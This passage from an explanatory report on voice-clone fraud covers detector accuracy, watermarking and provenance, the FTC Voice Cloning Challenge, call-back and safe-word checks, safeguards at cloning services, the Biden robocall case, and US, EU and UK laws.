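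A detector's operator chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more clones but also flags more genuine recordings. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of clones missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5% of clones and flags 5% of genuine recordings.

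Many researchers use data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, covered nearly 2,000 speakers and 32 attack methods, some of them designed to fool detectors. The organisers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the competition's training data reached 8.6%, and the best entry that could also use outside data and large pretrained models reached 2.6%.

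Detectors do worse on recordings from real use. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* dataset from material that circulated online or that people submitted for checking, including about 56 hours of audio. On this dataset, open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, using a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake. The best commercial audio detector was right about 89% of the time, which is better than most listeners manage in experiments.

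Much of the difficulty in detecting cloned speech comes from unfamiliar generators. Each generator leaves its own traces, and a detector trained on last year's models may miss those left by a new one. A detector can also come to rely on irrelevant patterns in its training data. In 2021, Müller and colleagues found that the length of the silence in clips from an earlier ASVspoof collection was a strong clue to which were fake. A detector could therefore score well on that collection while learning little about speech.

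Video detectors have the same weakness. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested two older detectors on the videos they had shown to students, which came from a collection that neither detector had trained on. The detectors scored 49% and 39%, while the students scored 63%. The better detector labeled 86% of the genuine videos as fake.

Phone calls also make clones harder to detect. A traditional line discards high frequencies, where some of the traces of cloning lie, and compression alters much of what remains. Background noise can hide more traces, and software that removes the noise can make a real voice sound processed. Developers can prepare for some of this by training detectors on phone audio. In the 2021 ASVspoof competition, the best detector had an equal error rate of 1.3% on speech sent over phone and internet lines. On a separate task, which used compressed audio and included speech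 from unfamiliar collections, the best result was 15.6%. Unfamiliar material therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than the phone line.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose a phone company screens 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are clones, with a detector that misclassifies 5% of clones and 5% of genuine calls. It catches 95 clones but also flags 49,995 genuine calls, so only about 0.2% of its 50,090 alarms are correct.

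Customers would soon learn to ignore such a warning. For at least half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 95 clones while flagging no more than 95 genuine calls, or about one in 10,500. A company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more clones. Screening every call would also require software to monitor everyone's conversations, which Barrington and colleagues consider a serious privacy concern.

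The same detector is more useful where clones are more common. If a bank screened only 10,000 calls requesting unusual payments, and 100 of them were clones, the detector would raise 590 alarms, 95 of them (16%) correct. Most would still be false, but staff could reasonably check 590 payments by other means.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can mark synthetic speech when they generate it. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) treats searching for flaws in the audio as the fallback for speech without such a mark. A watermarking program adds a pattern to the sound that is too faint to hear but that a matching detector can find. Developers often train the two programs together, distorting the marked audio so that the detector learns to recover the pattern from damaged copies. Meta's AudioSeal, released in 2024, can locate marked synthetic speech that someone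 has spliced into a genuine recording.

A good watermark should cause far fewer false alarms than an ordinary detector, because genuine speech is very unlikely to contain the pattern by accident. But the pattern is hard to keep intact. Many watermarks can survive trimming or ordinary file compression, but some newer compression programs rebuild speech from a compact code and may leave the watermark out. On a phone call, the watermark has to fit within the narrow range of frequencies the line carries and survive compression and gaps in the signal. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate removal, and none survived all of them.

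A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file. Under the main standard, C2PA, the recording device or editing program signs a description of the file's origin and a digital fingerprint of its contents. If someone changes the audio without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches, so tampering is easy to detect while the record stays attached. But many websites and messaging apps remove the record when they process an upload, and an ordinary phone call has none because it transmits sound rather than a file. Most genuine recordings also lack a record, so a missing one is only weak evidence that a recording is fake.

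Both methods require the generator's maker to take part. Resemble AI's Chatterbox adds a watermark by default, but its code is public, so a user can run a version that does not. Barrington and colleagues expect that scammers would switch to generators without watermarks. Laws that require labels on synthetic media have the same problem, because fraudsters have no reason to comply.

### The FTC Voice Cloning Challenge

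The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a competition in November 2023 for ways to protect people from cloned voices. In April 2024 it split $35,000 among three winners, AI Detect, DeFake and OriginStory. It also gave an award without prize money to Pindrop, an established security company that sells voice-clone detection.

OmniSpeech, a speech technology company in Maryland, developed AI Detect, which consumer and business apps can use to look for differences between human and synthetic speech. The company has since marketed it as a product. Like other detectors, it needs updating as new generators appear, and it would have to be extremely accurate to be useful on everyday calls.

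DeFake is meant to stop fraudsters from cloning a voice. Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis proposed adding small distortions to a recording before its owner puts it online. A listener still hears the same person, but the distortions push the speaker embedding (the numbers a program uses to represent a voice) towards a different voice, so a cloning program copies the wrong one. Zhang's group had already published the underlying method, AntiFake, in 2023 and reported that it worked more than 95% of the time against five speech generators. The group released the code. *De-AntiFake*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, showed that an attacker could undo much of the protection by cleaning the recording first. The method also cannot protect recordings that are already public.

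OriginStory, from Visar Berisha and colleagues at Arizona State University, verifies that speech comes from a human as they speak. Sensors next to the microphone detect physical signs of speaking, and the device marks the audio as coming from a live person. New voice generators would not make this obsolete, because the device checks for a live speaker instead of analysing the sound. But OriginStory was still at an early stage when it won in the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge, and it needs new hardware in the caller's phone and software at the other end that can read the mark. Until most genuine callers have such a phone, listeners will be able to infer almost nothing from an unmarked call.

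## What do verification procedures, cloning companies and laws achieve?

An employee or parent who can't recognise a clone can still check whether the real person made the request. The usual method is out-of-band verification, contacting that person through a channel the caller did not supply, such as a phone number already on file. This works equally well against voice clones, human mimics and hacked email accounts, and it doesn't need updating when voice generators improve.

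### Checks that do not depend on the voice

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition. He then received a phone call from someone whose voice convincingly copied Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal needed a currency-hedge transaction. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024).

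Lepido's account comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. The executive was already suspicious of the unfamiliar number and a slightly mechanical tone, so the question confirmed an existing doubt. It was a good question because the answer came from a recent private conversation, unlike a pet's name or a birthplace, which a fraudster might find on social media.

An attempted fraud against the advertising group WPP, made public that May, provides less evidence about which checks work, because WPP did not explain what gave the fraudsters away. They opened a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with a senior colleague. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage, and posed as Read in the chat window. Marketing Beat's *WPP CEO’s identity usurped by deepfake scammers* (2024) quotes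 a statement in which WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, "including the executive concerned".

Contact with the real relative has ended several distress scams. *The AI Deception Machine*, Ferraro's 2026 testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who was close to sending $9,000 in bail money in 2020 when his son happened to phone him. An Iowa couple reached their son before wiring $7,000 in 2023, according to a letter to federal regulators published by Vote Smart. Deborah Del Mastro called her daughter only after wiring the money. Arshad reports that the scammer had ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. Jennifer DeStefano, by contrast, had other mothers beside her who could make calls while she stayed on the line.

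Fraudsters can defeat a call-back by supplying the second contact themselves, as they did with the supposed lawyer in the Fideuram case. Replying through the same app does not help if they have taken over the real person's account, as police suspected in the Hong Kong merchant's case. A demand for secrecy discourages the victim from calling anyone, so some companies may need to tell staff that no executive can exempt a payment from the check.

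A second approver helps only if that person checks the request independently. At the New York investment firm, the operations department allegedly stopped a payment that a colleague had approved, whereas Fideuram's finance director relied on the chairman's word.

A delay on large transfers gives the victim time to calm down and ask someone. Arup's employee sent the money over about a week, so a hold on the first transfer might have saved most of it. Fraudsters can split a payment into amounts below the threshold, or invent a deadline to persuade staff to override the hold. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

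A family safe word costs nothing, but someone has to remember to ask for it in an apparent emergency, and a parent who hears sobbing may not. If the "daughter" doesn't answer, the parent may blame panic or injury, and the caller can hand the phone to a "lawyer" who wouldn't be expected to know the word. Calling the relative back avoids these problems, but it fails if the relative doesn't pick up.

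No published trial seems to have measured how much money safe words or call-backs save, and there seems to be no good survey of how many families would remember a safe word under pressure. Most of the evidence comes from individual successes, which people are more willing to publicise than cases where they forgot to check. The case for call-backs is still strong, because a fraudster who controls only their own phone cannot answer a call to the real person's number.

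### What American agencies advise

In March 2023, the FTC told people not to trust the voice in a family emergency call. It advised them to call the relative on a number they know and, if that fails, to try other family members or friends. In December 2024, the FBI also advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase. If a caller claims to represent a bank or other institution, it advised people to hang up and find the organisation's number themselves. It repeated the secret-word advice in its December 2025 notice on virtual kidnapping.

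The FBI also suggested listening to a caller's tone and choice of words. Ferraro gave similar advice in July 2026 and also recommended a pass phrase. In experiments, people are poor at detecting cloned voices, so judging a caller by ear could do harm if the listener skips the call-back because the voice sounds natural.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) wrote to financial institutions in November 2024, mainly about deepfakes in identity checks. It listed warning signs such as a customer photograph that matches an online gallery of AI-generated faces, or a customer who blames technical faults for switching to another method of communication during a live check. It recommended multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a face or voice, and asked banks to include a standard term in their reports of suspected deepfake fraud. The term should make such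 cases easier to count, but only those that banks notice.

### What the cloning companies check

ElevenLabs, one of the best-known voice-generation companies, opened its software to the public in January 2023. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were posting cloned celebrity voices making racist and violent remarks. The company restricted cloning to paying customers, whose payment details it could trace, and later released a tool that recognises audio made with its own software.

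The company has since added customer screening and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it’s me, voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. It also uses a "voice CAPTCHA", in which the user reads a text aloud so that software can compare their voice with the uploaded sample. It has used this test for its higher-quality clones but not for its instant clones, which need only a short recording.

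In March 2025, the non-profit organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six services. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. They looked for a technical mechanism that confirmed the speaker's consent, and at what each company asked about its customers. Four companies had no such mechanism, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

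| Service | Consent check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | Researchers could clone the voice from existing audio |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Researchers played a recording to get past the check, but the clone was not convincing |
| Descript | Record a spoken consent statement | A clone made with another service could read the statement |

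IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) provides the details of the two stronger checks. NBC Miami described Descript's check as the only somewhat effective one. But the technology journalist Claburn reported that Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new customers only for a name and email address. A company that knows so little about its customers would struggle to identify a fraudster afterwards or keep a banned one from returning.

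The test covered only what happens before a clone exists, so it could not measure how often companies later catch fraudsters by monitoring accounts. ElevenLabs, for example, relies on both automated and human reviews. Consumer Reports also wanted services to block phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Such a filter could catch a careless fraudster, but others could reword the phrases, and a phrase like "I've had an accident" is also plausible in an audiobook.

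Some companies have changed since the test. Meta bought PlayHT, by then called PlayAI, in July 2025. Speechify now asks users to read a script, but does not check whether they read the right words, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The advocacy group's testers say they could also play or upload a recording, tick a box and receive a clone. They used the service to generate fake messages from a grandchild asking for $5,000 bail and a boss requesting gift cards, as well as one in Joe Biden's voice. The group was asking regulators to act against Speechify, so it had a reason to present the results unfavourably, but anyone with an account could repeat the tests.

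In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how many users had tried to clone voices without consent, and how many of them the companies had caught before the clone was made (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked ElevenLabs how often its block on public figures fails. These figures are needed because a list of safeguards gives little evidence of how well they work. ElevenLabs responded with a general statement that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other companies did not immediately comment, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

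Even perfect controls at all these companies would not affect openly released models that anyone can run at home. These controls probably do more to stop casual criminals, who want a website that works immediately, than a group that can steal tens of millions of dollars and hire someone to install a free model.

### The Biden robocall

A hosted service also keeps records, which helped investigators in the best-known American case. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account responsible. A New Orleans magician then told NBC News that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the audio. Kramer admitted commissioning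 the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires a person's consent before anyone calls them with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and lets recipients sue for at least $500 per unlawful call. Courts can still disagree with the ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that district judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the law.

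The penalties in the case did not depend on that ruling. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for breaking caller ID rules, because the calls falsely displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million in a settlement and agreed to stricter checks. It had given the calls the highest level of caller ID verification without confirming that the customer had a right to use the number.

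New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it and Biden was not on the ballot. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him on all counts, even though the clone's origin was known and he admitted his part. The acquittal had more to do with election law than with AI, and a fraudster who had taken money would be easier to convict.

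### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. Impersonation was already illegal, but the rule lets the agency go directly to federal court for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had made refunds much harder to obtain. The rule covers anyone who falsely poses as a company's officer or employee, so it already applies to a fake finance chief. It does not cover a scammer who poses as a grandchild or as Brad Pitt without claiming a link to a business.

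The FTC proposed closing that gap in February 2024 by extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked for comments on making suppliers liable if they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. Trade groups objected that the maker of any general-purpose tool has some reason to know that somebody will misuse it. Supporters replied that a company that ignores obvious warning signs should be held responsible. The dispute is mainly about how specific the warning has to be, since a cloning company surely knows that fraudsters exist but may not know that a particular customer is one.

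The extension was still a proposal when Ferraro testified in July 2026, and there is no sign that the FTC has adopted it since. After someone impersonated Marco Rubio in 2025, more than 75,000 people signed a petition asking the agency to "recommence" work on it, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

Liability for suppliers looks even less likely. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and took a narrower approach to tools that others misuse. Winters (2026), in *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, cites the reversal as part of a push to deregulate AI.

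The Consumer Federation of America also argues that regulators could act against Speechify without a new rule. The FTC Act already bans practices that cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. Speechify might invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for material their users provide. The group responds that Speechify's software creates the audio instead of merely hosting it. The software does seem to create the sound of the voice, but the user chooses the words and supplies the sample, so a court might divide the responsibility.

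### Which laws can reach a fraudster?

Ordinary fraud laws already apply to cloned voices, and they carry the heaviest penalties. In 2025, a New York man was sentenced to four to eight years in prison for his part in a scheme that took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. Victims said the callers had sounded like their relatives, according to the Joint Economic Committee. Pennsylvania and Washington state have made digital forgery an offence, which may help prosecutors when an impersonator is caught before victims send any money.

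Criminal law can also work across borders, as the arrests in Spain and Britain over the alleged $129 million scheme show. But police must first identify the suspects, who must be in a country willing to extradite or prosecute them. In that case, the group allegedly kept operating for about 19 months during the investigation. An international investigation is much less likely when a family loses $5,000 to a caller abroad.

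Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, treats a person's voice as their property. It allows lawsuits over unauthorised clones and also covers tools whose primary purpose is to make them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, regards the law as an essential protection for artists and everyday users. It suits a singer who wants to stop a fake song, because the record label or website publishing it usually has an address and assets. It is much less useful against an anonymous caller, and the right to sue belongs to the person whose voice was copied, who is often not the person who lost money. A general cloning service could also argue that its primary purpose is lawful narration.

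The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States and require online platforms to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, but in July 2026 there was still no national deepfake law of this kind. Takedowns could help with celebrity investment advertisements, which stay online long enough for someone to report them, but not with phone calls, which end before anyone can complain.

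The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make voice or video generators to mark the output in a form software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. These duties began to apply in August 2026, though generators already on the market were given a short grace period for marking. The rules cover foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU and developers that release their systems openly. Fraudsters will ignore the duty to disclose, so any protection against them depends on the embedded marks.

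In Britain, fraud victims can get a refund even if nobody finds the fraudster. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. In the first months, banks returned nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible cases. American law mainly protects customers from transfers they did not authorise, so a parent tricked into sending bail money has less protection because they authorised the payment.

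Making both banks pay gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money, wherever the callers are. But the rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, and they exclude cash, international payments and cryptocurrency transfers. Even if the same rules had applied everywhere, they would not have covered Arup, Fideuram, the $15,000 in cash from Florida or Del Mastro's wires to Mexico.
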